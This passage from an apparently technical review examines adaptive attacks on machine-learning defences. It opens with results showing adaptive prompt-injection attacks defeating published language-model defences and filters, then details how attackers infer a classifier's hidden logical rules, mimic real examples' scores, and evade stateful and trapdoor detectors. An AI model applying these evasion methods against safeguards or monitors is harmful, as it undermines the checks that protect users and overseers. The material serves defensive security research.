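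*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, had a lower attack success rate than the other filters, at 71%.

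Nearly all of these attacks were black-box attacks, because they needed only what the defended system returned, which sometimes included a filter's confidence score. The earlier tests had therefore overstated black-box accuracy by as much as 90 points. But b need not be as large for the rule-based image defence, because an image attacker must stay within a small distance of the original photograph, whereas an attacker who writes text can rewrite it completely.

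MELON, one of the 12, relies on a secret, as Melacci and colleagues hoped their defence could. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. The attacker isn't supposed to know about the second run. Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of attempts without using any knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of it, a difference of 19 percentage points. This is close to the comparison missing for the rule-based defence, because they ran the same kind of search attack with and without knowledge of the secret. The uninformed attack found inputs that passed the hidden check by chance, much as APGD-CE satisfied rules it never used.

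Automated attacks may still understate the danger. In a contest with more than 500 people, the participants beat every scenario they faced. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Some defenders object that such tests measure something different. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, limits its claims to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. It argues that an adaptive attacker has the extra capability of repeated access to the particular system. The objection is fair if the claim stays that narrow, but a deployed system may face adaptive attackers too. *RAISED*'s own adaptive test mostly failed to start, because the attack's reward stayed at zero and left the optimiser no signal to improve on. The paper concedes that this isn't evidence of robustness,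 for much the same reason that a flat gradient isn't.

The newer tests also have scoring problems. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. However, it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the rise may come from the selection. The number of attempts matters too. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which show attack success rates of 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Two attackers with the same knowledge would therefore differ by 58.3 percentage points if one had a single attempt and the other had a hundred.

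Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, which checks a model's actions against fixed rules outside the model. Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack reached only 2.6%. An adaptive attacker could have reused the standard attacks, so the lower figure suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, unless the difference is due to chance. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack template on one small model, and claim only that the result is consistent with such rules being harder to beat. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, are less optimistic about Progent because it lets a language model update the rules after reading text that an attacker may have written.

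A simpler check held up in a longer test in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at making a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The filter examines the finished text that the attacker wants to get out, whereas the rule check on photographs relies only on the network's own scores, which the attacker can change.

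## Learning hidden rules from public data

A rule such as "every cat is an animal" holds in any correctly labelled collection of photographs, whoever owns it. An attacker who doesn't have the defender's rules can therefore look for them in public data, without sending the defender any pictures. Melacci and colleagues described the difficulty of doing this in practice as an open issue.

### Deleting every rule that an example breaks

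The computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a simple method for learning rules from examples in 1984. The learner lists every rule of a certain form, then deletes each rule that an example breaks. The remaining rules are the learned set.

Each rule on the list is a clause, which is a series of statements, joined by "or", that a class is present or absent. "Cat implies animal" becomes "not a cat, or an animal". A clause's length is the number of classes in it, and an example breaks the clause only if every statement in the clause is false for that example.

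The four classes from the earlier example (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) give 8 clauses of length one, such as "every picture shows a cat". They give 24 clauses of length two, because each of the six pairs of classes allows four combinations of present and absent. In this example, the attacker has four labelled photographs.

| Photograph | Classes present | Clauses deleted | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|---|
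| None yet | | | 32 |
| Cat | cat, animal | 10 | 22 |
| Dog | animal | 4 | 18 |
| Motorbike | motorbike, vehicle | 9 | 9 |
| Car | vehicle | 2 | 7 |

The cat photograph deletes "no picture shows a cat", for example, and "every animal is a vehicle". Seven clauses survive all four photographs:

- A cat is an animal.
- A motorbike is a vehicle.
- A vehicle is not an animal.
- A cat is not a vehicle.
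- A cat is not a motorbike.
- A motorbike is not an animal.
- Every picture shows an animal or a vehicle.

The first three are the defender's own rules, and the next three follow from them. The defender's remaining rule, that every picture shows at least one of the four classes, has length four and so was never on the list, but any output that satisfies the last of the surviving rules also satisfies this one. The attacker has therefore learned the full content of the defender's rules from four photographs.

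Until a car appeared in the data, the list of rules still included "every vehicle is a motorbike". This rule is false, but believing it hardly limits an attacker, who will never try to pass off a picture as a car but can still pass it off as a motorbike.

Correctly labelled examples can't eliminate a true rule, so every true rule on the initial list remains at the end. Outputs that satisfy all the remaining rules therefore satisfy every true rule of the listed length. Some remaining rules may hold only by chance in the sample, but these only restrict the attacker more than necessary. The attacker doesn't need to know which of the remaining rules the defender checks or how the constraint loss weights them, because if every penalty is close to zero, so is any weighted sum of them.

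### The list for 33 classes

ANIMALS has 33 classes, made up of seven animals and 26 features. A clause of length k consists of k different classes, each marked as present or absent, so there are C(33, k) × 2ᵏ possible clauses of that length, where C(33, k) is the number of ways to choose k classes from the 33.

| Longest clause allowed | Clauses on the list |
|---|---|
| 2 classes | 2,178 |
| 3 classes | 45,826 |
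| 4 classes | 700,546 |
| 5 classes | 8,295,298 |
| 6 classes | 79,179,650 |

For clauses of length two, a table of how often each pair of labels occurs together is enough, because each clause rules out one of the pair's four combinations and survives exactly when that combination never occurs. The defender's if-then rules can be longer. For example, the rule that a black bird with long legs and a long neck that doesn't fly is an ostrich involves six classes. No if-then rule for ANIMALS involves more, so a list of about 79 million clauses covers them all.

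Checking 79 million clauses is still manageable. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) ran a version of Valiant's method on a workstation, where it took about 0.11 microseconds to check one clause against one example. At that speed, checking all 79 million against 5,808 fully labelled photographs, as many as in the ANIMALS training set, would take about 14 hours.

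Two of the defender's rules are too long for the list. One requires at least one of the seven animals, and the other requires at least one of the 26 features. A list of clauses up to length 26 would hold about five quadrillion of them. But shorter clauses that survive imply both rules on this dataset. All seven animals are mammals or birds, so "mammal or bird" survives, and it guarantees at least one feature. "A mammal is a cheetah, tiger, giraffe or zebra" and "a bird is an albatross, ostrich or penguin" also survive, although they are false outside this dataset. Together with "mammal or bird", they guarantee one of the seven animals. An attacker could also guess that such rules exist and test the two directly.

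Melacci and colleagues mention that they were working on neural networks that extract this type of rule automatically. Such a tool would be equally useful to attackers and defenders.

### Rules learned from network traffic and web pages

Sheatsley and colleagues applied the method to rules that define a valid input record. They used records of network connections, each either benign or one of four kinds of attack, and features of 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages that imitate a legitimate site. To keep the list of clauses short, they used only 11 features per connection and 10 per web page.

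Many of these features have more than two values, so their clauses contain sets of values. Suppose the service SSH appears in the data only with the protocol TCP, NTP only with UDP, and DNS with both. The method then learns two clauses: "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". These clauses exclude SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, which never appear in the data. A clustering program first divides the values of numerical features into ranges.

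Learning 5,330 clauses from the network data took three minutes, and learning 1,995 from the web pages took seven seconds. The network rules checked by hand included facts that experts already knew, such as that a rejected connection carries zero bytes.

They then attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent, using the true weights but ignoring the rules. Up to 82% of the resulting adversarial examples broke the learned rules. A search program tried to repair each one by changing up to a fifth of its features. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules this way restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

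Sheatsley and colleagues counted an adversarial example as correctly classified whenever the program failed to repair it, which happened on the phishing data for about 40% of the examples from projected gradient descent. Much of the restored accuracy may therefore reflect the limits of the repair program, so it doesn't show that the rules made those attacks impossible. They also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and the program could repair almost all of them.

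The one-sided guarantee was also weaker in these experiments than in the general method. To give the attacker as much freedom as possible, Sheatsley and colleagues allowed only one value or range per feature in each clause. Neither clause in the SSH example would have been allowed, because each contains a pair of services. An input could therefore pass all the learned rules and still be impossible.

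Some of the learned rules were also accidental. When the rules were learned only from the training data, 1.7% of the real connections in the test set and 0.45% of the real web pages broke at least one. The training connections alone left 5,874 clauses, 544 more than the full data. A defender who rejected every input that broke a learned rule would turn away some honest users, whereas an attacker who obeyed a few unnecessary rules would only lose some options.

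### Why an earlier study found no protection

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) attacked network-intrusion classifiers with adversarial examples that obeyed learned rules. They reported misclassification rates above 95% and concluded that such rules "do not appear to make a domain robust". The two papers used the same dataset of network connections but differed in almost everything else.

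| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Features per connection | 41 | 11 |
| Learned rules | which feature values can occur with each protocol | 5,330 clauses across all features |
| Attack | changes features one at a time and obeys the rules at every step | changes many features freely, then tries to repair the result |
| Invalid result | the attack avoids it | counts as a failed attack |

In the 2020 study, the researchers used their expertise to choose the protocol as the feature that limits the others. They allowed a value with a protocol if at least one training connection had both. These rules are much looser than the 2021 ones because they don't, for example, relate the service directly to the number of bytes.

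The 2020 attack also had a better way of staying within the rules. If it changed the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which only runs over TCP, it switched the protocol to TCP and set every feature that TCP doesn't use to zero. In one typical run, it changed about four features per connection. When the researchers let it change only five randomly chosen features, it still succeeded nearly half the time.

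No experiment tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But the 2021 attack that changed one feature at a time also kept to the rules far more often than projected gradient descent, which suggests that the choice of attack mattered a lot.

The 2020 study also tested whether adversarial examples that fool one network transfer to another. The researchers split the training data into five parts and trained a separate network on each. In the experiments on network data, an average of 73% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. The average rose to 97% when the researchers applied a single pattern of changes to every input.

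This is close to the attacker in the open question, who has learned the rules from data but doesn't have the target's weights. Such an attacker seems able to do very well against rules about inputs, because only the misclassification has to transfer to the target. If the rules are about outputs, the target's scores must also satisfy them.

### Copying the scores of a real example

If the list includes clauses of every length, Valiant's method memorises the data. Sheatsley and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their clauses, that the strictest set of clauses learned accepts only the training examples.

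On ANIMALS, this can happen with quite short clauses. Suppose every photograph of a species has the same 26 feature labels, so the dataset contains only seven label combinations. Any other combination has a "mammal" label that differs from that of at least three of the seven animals. It also differs from each of the other animals (at most four) in at least one class. "Mammal" and one such class for each of those animals form a clause of at most five classes. All seven animals satisfy this clause, but the new combination breaks it. An attacker who obeys every surviving clause of length up to five must therefore reproduce the exact labels of one of the seven animals.

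If that is where the rules lead, the attacker can skip them and copy a real example from the start. The constraint loss depends only on the classifier's scores. If r is a real photograph of an ostrich that the defence accepts, and the altered photograph x′ gets the same scores as r, the defence has to accept x′ too. So the attacker looks for the x′ within distance ε of the original that makes

|f(x′) − f(r)|

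as small as possible, where f(x) is the list of all the scores for x. This works for any rules that r satisfies, including false ones that no data would reveal.

In the four-class example, a photo of a real cat might score 0.95 for "cat", 0.97 for "animal", 0.03 for "motorbike" and 0.02 for "vehicle", which gives a constraint loss of 0.08. A motorbike image altered to get the same scores would also have a loss of 0.08, well below the 0.23 of the rule-aware fake.

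Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, used imitation to beat a detector called The Odds are Odd. The detector repeatedly adds random noise to a picture and measures how the logits change. In ordinary adversarial examples, the noise tends to push the logits back towards the true class. The detector's designers had reported that it caught 99% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean pictures.

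For each class, Hosseini and colleagues computed the average logits of clean pictures and of the same pictures with noise. Their attack then pushed an altered picture's logits towards both averages for the target class. They tested it on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range.

At one noise level, with 5% of clean pictures wrongly flagged, the detector caught 99.9% of examples from a standard attack. It caught 48.8% when the attacker used noisy copies while computing the changes, and only 2.2% when the attacker imitated the logits. A new detector trained on the imitations caught 62.7% of them, but an attack that targeted both the classifier and the new detector lowered that rate to 1.7%.

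One reason to be careful about applying this to a rule-based defence is that Hosseini and colleagues copied an average, and an average can break rules that every real example satisfies. Suppose half the motorbike photographs show only a wheel and the other half only a headlight, with logits of 4 for the visible part and −4 for the hidden one. The average logit for each part is 0, so both scores are 0.5. If "motorbike" scores 1, the penalty for breaking the rule "a motorbike has a wheel or a headlight" is 0.25, although it is almost zero for every real photograph. Copying a single photograph's logits avoids this problem.

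The other reason is that their attacker had the target's weights and knew how the detector worked. Mahmood and colleagues asked whether an attacker who doesn't know the type of test could still get past it by querying the system. Copying is also harder than obeying rules. On ANIMALS, the attacker would have to match 33 scores within the permitted change, whereas a rule-aware attacker can use any combination the rules allow.

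### Attacks that use a public hierarchy of labels

Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to learn the rules because someone has already published them. WordNet, a public database of English words, records facts such as that a car is a kind of vehicle. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) uses WordNet both to detect attacks and to get past the detector.

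They used two photo collections, PASCAL-VOC with 20 labels and NUS-WIDE with 80. They added broader classes from WordNet, such as "vehicle", for totals of 35 and 116, and arranged all the labels in a tree. Their detector raises an alarm if the classifier reports a broad class without any of the narrower classes below it. An attack that removes "bicycle" but leaves "wheeled vehicle" may therefore trigger the alarm. The paper's introduction also gives the reverse case, a bicycle that isn't a wheeled vehicle, as a sign of attack, but the detector's two formal conditions are equivalent and don't cover it.

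Each attack tried to remove one randomly chosen label that the classifier had reported, changing each pixel value by no more than 0.004. Mahmood and Elhamifar compared four versions of the attack. The versions differed in whether they used the tree to decide which other labels had to change and whether they held the remaining labels fixed. All four used the target's weights and projected gradient descent. For a classifier called ML-GCN, the table shows how often each version removed the label without raising an alarm anywhere in the tree.

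| Uses the tree | Holds the remaining labels fixed | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 28.1% | 4.8% |
| No | Yes | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| Yes | No | 55.0% | 15.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 99.6% |

All four versions removed the chosen label at least 97% of the time, so the differences in the table come almost entirely from the detector. Holding the remaining labels fixed without using the tree backfired on PASCAL-VOC, because it kept the "vehicle" label after "bicycle" was removed. Using the tree without holding the remaining labels fixed let labels change elsewhere in the picture, which caused other alarms.

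This experiment compares rule-aware and rule-blind attacks that use the same weights and optimiser, a comparison missing from the tests of the defence by Melacci and colleagues. Across three classifiers and both datasets, the best rule-aware attack beat the better rule-blind one by 36.9 to 84.1 percentage points. On ANIMALS, the corresponding change from APGD-CE to the rule-aware attack added at most 5.9 points.

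The setting probably explains much of the difference. The tree detector has no tolerance, so it flags an image if even one label is inconsistent, while the defence of Melacci and colleagues accepts any total violation below its threshold. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attacks also had to remove a particular label, whereas APGD-CE could produce whichever wrong animal was easiest. Their rule-blind attacks were simple, and stronger ones might have found more outputs that satisfied the tree by accident. Mahmood and Elhamifar didn't measure how many unaltered photographs the detector would wrongly flag, so it isn't clear whether anyone could use such a strict detector in practice.

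Mahmood and Elhamifar's attacker knew the weights and had exactly the same tree as the defender. An outsider using WordNet might build a slightly different tree, because building the original required choosing a meaning for each ambiguous word and a single parent for each label, but most of it would probably be the same. Melacci and colleagues point out that experts can write down such rules with less effort than it takes to label large batches of examples, and an attacker saves the same effort.

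### Missing labels, wrong labels and hidden classes

Valiant's guarantee assumes complete and correct labels. When labels are missing, the learner keeps every true rule but also too many false ones. In the ANIMALS training data used by Melacci and colleagues, about 1,740 photographs had labels, and each was missing 90% of its labels. If the gaps are random, only about 17 photographs have labels for both classes in any given pair. A false clause of length two that a tenth of all photographs would break then has roughly a one in six chance of surviving.

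The method fails for clauses of length six. Fewer than one in 500 sets of six classes would have even one photograph with all six labels, so nearly every clause on the list would remain. For any six classes, the list contains 64 clauses that can't all be true at once, so no output could satisfy all the remaining clauses. The attacker would have to use only short clauses or fill in the missing labels. Filling them in might not take long on ANIMALS, because if every member of a species has the same features, seven animals and 26 features require only 182 yes-or-no judgements.

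Wrong labels are more dangerous to the attacker because they lead it to delete true rules. If 1% of cat photographs lack the label "animal" by mistake, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and one is enough to delete the rule "cat implies animal". The attacker can require several violations before deleting a rule, but then it loses the strict guarantee.

An attacker who learns rules from a classifier's outputs instead of from true labels would delete a true rule each time the classifier broke it, and networks break the rules on some ordinary photographs, especially on PASCAL-Part. Learning from true labels avoids this, but the defender's check applies to the target's scores. The attacker also can't discover a mistaken rule in the defender's file from true labels. If the defender has written that feathers imply a mammal, the attacker will delete that rule after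 seeing the first correctly labelled albatross.

Hidden auxiliary classes are a bigger obstacle, because the attacker can only learn rules that relate classes they have labels for. If the defender checks for hooves and the attacker's data has no labels for hooves, more of the same data won't reveal the rule. The attacker could add every feature that seems plausible, but this would require more labelling and a much longer list.

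An attacker may be able to fool some systems without knowing the rules or the names of the hidden classes. The last-layer classifiers of Melacci and colleagues compute all 33 scores by passing the output of a public ResNet50 through a single layer of their own. An attacker who guessed this could alter a photograph so that ResNet50's output closely matched its output for a real ostrich. If the match were exact, every score would match too, including the hidden ones, whatever the weights of the final layer. Melacci and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and it is an open question how close the match could be within the permitted change. The attack should work less well on the fine-tuned classifiers, where the defender has also changed some of the earlier weights.

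In most other cases, the attacker has to satisfy the learned rules on a substitute and hope that the target's scores satisfy them too. Suppose an attack puts 16 rules at risk, and each one that holds on the substitute has a 95% chance of holding on the target. If the chances are independent, all 16 hold only 44% of the time. The rejection threshold allows small violations, and many rules won't be at risk in a given attack, so the actual drop in the attack's success rate could be much smaller. None of these studies measured it, because Hosseini and colleagues and Mahmood and Elhamifar gave their attackers the weights, and the 2020 transfer tests concerned rules about inputs.

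## Learning hidden structure from the defender's answers

An attacker can't learn from public data which rules the defender wrote down, how much weight each has, or whether some are mistaken. The defender's answers depend on all of this, so an attacker who can send pictures to the system might learn about the rules from those answers.

### What one refusal reveals

When the system refuses a picture, the attacker learns that the constraint loss was above the rejection threshold, but not which rule the outputs broke. In the earlier four-class example, the fake cat made without knowledge of the rules had a loss of 0.91, of which 0.72 came from "cat implies animal". The attacker would get the same refusal for a picture that broke ten rules by 0.04 each.

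Scores help the attacker narrow down the cause. Suppose "cat" and "motorbike" are main classes, and "animal" and "vehicle" are auxiliary classes. The table shows what the attacker could learn about the fake cat from three kinds of answer.

| What the system returns | Answer for the fake cat | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Label or refusal | refused | the total violation was too large |
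| Main-class scores and refusal | cat 0.9, motorbike 0.1, refused | the main classes look fine, so a hidden score probably didn't fit |
| All scores and refusal | cat 0.9, animal 0.2, motorbike 0.1, vehicle 0.8, refused | the likely causes are a cat that isn't an animal and a cat that is a vehicle |

If the system withholds the scores when it refuses, the attacker can look at a slightly different picture that it accepts.

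With every score visible, the attacker can calculate the penalty for any rule they can think of. Only the threshold and the weights remain unknown, and a rule that the defender doesn't use has a weight of zero. The defender refuses an input when the weighted sum of the penalties is above the threshold and accepts it otherwise, so estimating the weights from many answers is the same task as training a linear classifier. With 33 classes, there are 2,112 possible rules about exactly two classes, which is a small number of weights to estimate in machine learning. If rules can involve up to six classes, the number rises to 79 million.

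An acceptance can be more useful to the attacker than a refusal. If the system accepts a picture, no single weighted penalty can be above the threshold, so the attacker can eliminate every candidate rule that the scores badly break. From a refusal, the attacker learns only that at least one of the broken candidates is real, or that several small violations added up. Melacci and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each rule, which would make the check stricter but also make each refusal easier to interpret, because small violations of different rules could no longer add up to a refusal.

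### Testing a single rule

Ordinary photographs are almost useless for testing whether the defender checks the rule "cat implies animal". A photograph of a real cat might score 0.95 for "cat" and 0.97 for "animal". The penalty under the rule would be only 0.03, so the defender would accept the photograph whether or not it checks the rule.

To test whether the defence uses the rule that every cat is an animal, the attacker needs a picture that the defender's network scores as a cat but not as an animal. No photograph shows a cat that isn't an animal, and it doesn't matter how a person or a substitute model classifies the picture, so the attacker has to fool the defender's network first.

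Suppose the attacker produces scores of 0.9 for "cat", 0.2 for "animal" and 0.05 for each of the other two classes. With the defender's four rules, the loss is 0.85. Without "cat implies animal", it would be 0.13, below the threshold of 0.3. An acceptance would therefore rule out "cat implies animal", at least with a weight of 1. A refusal wouldn't confirm it, because the same scores also break another possible rule, "every picture shows an animal or a vehicle", with a penalty of 0.76. Raising "vehicle" would satisfy that rule but break "a cat is not a vehicle". Each refusal leaves several rules that could explain it, and the attacker needs a different combination of scores to tell them apart.

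Hidden auxiliary classes make the test much harder. If the system doesn't show the score for "animal", an acceptance might mean there is no such rule, or just that "animal" rose along with "cat". On ANIMALS, the attacker would see only seven of the 33 scores, and every if-then rule involves at least one hidden class. The attacker could estimate the hidden scores with a substitute model, but any error in its estimates would look like evidence about the rules.

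Because the system also rejects about one in ten clean pictures, the attacker would have to repeat each test on several pictures before trusting the result.

### Settings inferred from scores

Researchers have inferred other hidden details of a classifier from its answers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) looked for 12 facts about networks that read handwritten digits, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the amount of training data. The researchers trained thousands of networks with different settings and sent the same 100 pictures to each. They used the answers from 5,000 of the networks to train another model to predict the settings, then tested it on 1,000 other networks.

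| Answers available for each picture | Average accuracy over the 12 facts |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 34.9% |
| Most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| All ten scores | 73.4% |

An attacker learns little from the most likely digit for an ordinary picture, because good networks agree on almost all of them. Specially designed pictures were more informative. Using one such picture per fact and seeing only the top label, the attacker inferred facts about the network with an average accuracy of 52.7%. Accuracy was 94.8% for whether the network used a standard operation called max pooling.

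Knowing a setting didn't help the attack much. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Oh and colleagues inferred which of five families of architecture the target belonged to. With 100 queries they were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then attacked the target through substitutes:

| What the attacker used | Target's misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| Substitutes from several families | 82.2% |
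| Substitutes from the inferred family | 85.7% |
| Substitutes from the correct family | 86.2% |
| The target's own weights | 100% |

The inference closed only 3.5 points of the 17.8-point gap between the uninformed and white-box attacks. These rates also include ordinary mistakes, because the networks misclassified 28% to 38% of unaltered photographs.

The method requires a large collection of networks that resemble the target. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DREAM* that earlier work assumed the attacker had the target's training dataset, and propose a method that doesn't need it.

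An attacker could try the same approach on rules by training many networks with different rule sets and comparing their answers. Training with rules changes a network's scores, so the scores may contain traces of the rules. But if the defender uses the rules only to check outputs, they can affect which pictures the system refuses but not the scores.

### A hidden step identified from labels alone

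Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, inferred a system's hidden preprocessing from only the top label it returned. Most image systems crop, shrink or compress a picture before passing it to the network. If a system shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by dropping pixels, only about one pixel in 21 reaches the network. An attacker who doesn't know this makes most of their changes to pixels that have no effect.

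The table shows the average number of queries needed to identify each hidden step, and the average length of the change that one label-only attack needed with and without knowing the step. A shorter change means a stronger attack. With no hidden step, the length was 3.6.

| Hidden step | Queries to identify it | Change needed, step unknown | Change needed, step known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping the edges | 52 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
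| Shrinking by dropping pixels | 49 for common sizes, 632 for any size | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| JPEG compression | 70 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

For shrinking, the uninformed attack needed a change 4.6 times as long as with no hidden step, which matches the ratio of 1,024 to 224. One would expect this if the attack spread its changes evenly over all the pixels, including those the system drops.

Sitawarin and colleagues identified the steps on models hosted by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but measured the attacks on another network. They concluded that knowing the hidden step matters more than having a better attack. Their results for shrinking support this, since the weakest informed attack needed a change of length 5.8 and the best uninformed one needed 16.5. For cropping, however, the best uninformed attack needed a change of only 4.2, less than the 5.8 needed by the weakest informed one.

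An attacker can easily check a guess about a resizing step. If the guess is right, two different pictures that shrink to the same small picture must get the same label, whatever the network does. There is no equivalent check for a logical rule, because a rule acts on scores that the attacker can only influence through the network. Resizing also leaves few options to try, since the common steps in this test combined seven sizes with two methods, 14 combinations in all.

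### Refusals as a guide

A query attack usually sends many nearly identical pictures, so some defences store recent queries and refuse a new one if it is too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed an early defence of this type. The attacker doesn't know how the defence measures similarity or how similar a query must be to be refused.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used refusals to find out how different the queries had to be to avoid refusal. The table shows their results against the Blacklight defence, on 100 small colour photographs per attack. The NES attack uses the target's scores, while SurFree and Boundary use only its labels.

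| Attack on Blacklight | Stops when refused | Replaces refused queries | Also learns the required difference | Average queries, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended model, so the defence added about 640. At the commercial prices Feng and colleagues quote, $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost the attacker less than a dollar. The largest extra cost they found was about $18, for a label-only attack on ImageNet. The 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that safeguards on language models are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to a system's responses.

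This experiment is the closest of the group to an attack on the rule-based defence, because the attacker learned from refusals. But the attacker had to learn only one quantity for each stage of the attack. More different queries were refused less often, so the attacker could find the right setting by repeatedly halving the range. A rule-based defence has no such single setting to find, because a change that satisfies one rule may break another.

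The SurFree result may matter more for rule-based defences. SurFree succeeded 79% of the time by replacing refused queries, without learning what the defence measured. An attacker might get past hidden rules in the same way, without inferring them, by treating a refusal as another sign that a change has failed. The tests by Melacci and colleagues don't show whether this would work, because Square, their only attack that searched using the target's scores, aimed only at the classification.

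Success would depend on whether any pictures close enough to the original are misclassified but still accepted, and whether the search can reach them. APGD-CE found many such pictures on ANIMALS without using the rules, so they exist. But it had gradients to guide it, and an attacker can't tell from a refusal how to change the picture.

### A secret that ordinary attacks expose

The results of ordinary attacks sometimes reveal the secret. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that plants "trapdoors" in a network. During training, the defender teaches the network to give a certain wrong answer whenever a chosen pattern appears in a picture. Attacks that follow the gradient tend to find this shortcut, and the altered pictures then produce activity inside the network similar to the pattern's. A detector compares this activity with a stored "signature".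 The detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples from six standard attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures.

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) showed that an attacker with the weights can estimate the signature without any queries. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so the average activity produced by the attacker's own adversarial examples is close to the signature. With the true signature, his attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02, whereas the designers had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean picture, so guessing would score 0.5. Carlini says that the defence also fails when the attack uses the estimated signature, but he gives no separate figure.

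The designers responded by adding randomness, for example by having the detector ignore a random selection of the network's units. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports a later attack that evaded a version with this change, and the designers confirmed the result.

A trapdoor signature is a single list of numbers, and every successful ordinary attack provides an estimate of it. Rules don't attract attacks in this way, so an attack that doesn't take them into account may break several rules or none, and averaging its results wouldn't show which combinations the defender forbids. An attacker who has the weights but not the rules can learn more from the network's scores on ordinary photographs, because training with the rules pushes those scores towards combinations that the rules allow.

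### How many answers a rule set would take

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. This sets a minimum number of queries for identifying a hidden part exactly, if the attacker starts with no idea which possibilities are more likely.

| Hidden part | Possibilities | Fewest yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common resizing step | 14 | 4 |
| Settings of a digit network | 18,144 | 15 |
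| 16 rules of up to six classes each, from 33 classes | about 10¹¹³ | 376 |

Real attacks need more queries than the theoretical minimum. Identifying a common resizing step took 49 queries rather than 4, mostly because finding a suitable pair of pictures took about 40. If the system refuses only one ordinary photograph in ten, each answer gives less than half as much information as it would if the system refused half of them, so the minimum for learning the rules rises to about 800 queries.

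Even 100 times as many queries would cost only about $80 to $120 at the prices above, so the size of the rule set offers little protection by itself. The main obstacle is producing pictures that test the rules when most of the scores are hidden.

Unlike a cryptographic key, the rules aren't random, and most of them are true statements that an attacker can guess or learn from labelled data. The defender's answers can add information about the defender's mistakes. If the file wrongly includes a rule that feathers imply a mammal, the system may refuse real albatrosses more often than real zebras. The attacker could notice this with ordinary photographs, but would learn only that something was wrong with the rules for birds or with the network's scores for them.

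### What the defender can do, and what it costs users

A defender can hide refusals by returning a random label instead. Feng and colleagues expect that an attacker could still recognise the random answers from their distribution. Random labels would also mislead honest users. On ANIMALS, a random choice among seven animals is wrong six times out of seven, so if the system refuses 10% of clean photographs, about 8.6% of all clean photographs would get a wrong label with no warning. An explicit refusal lets the user try another photograph or ask a person. Returning the network's own label would hide the refusal completely, but the attack would then succeed.

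Limiting queries works best if an attacker can't easily get more accounts. Feng and colleagues tested a defence that bans accounts for sending too many similar pictures, and their attacks beat it with averages of 2 to 21 accounts. Blacklight avoids this weakness by comparing queries across all users, but it had the high failure rates shown above. A check for similar queries might also miss someone studying the rules, because they can send a different photograph each time. A limit on the total number of queries would catch this, but it would also stop an honest user with thousands of wildlife photographs to sort.

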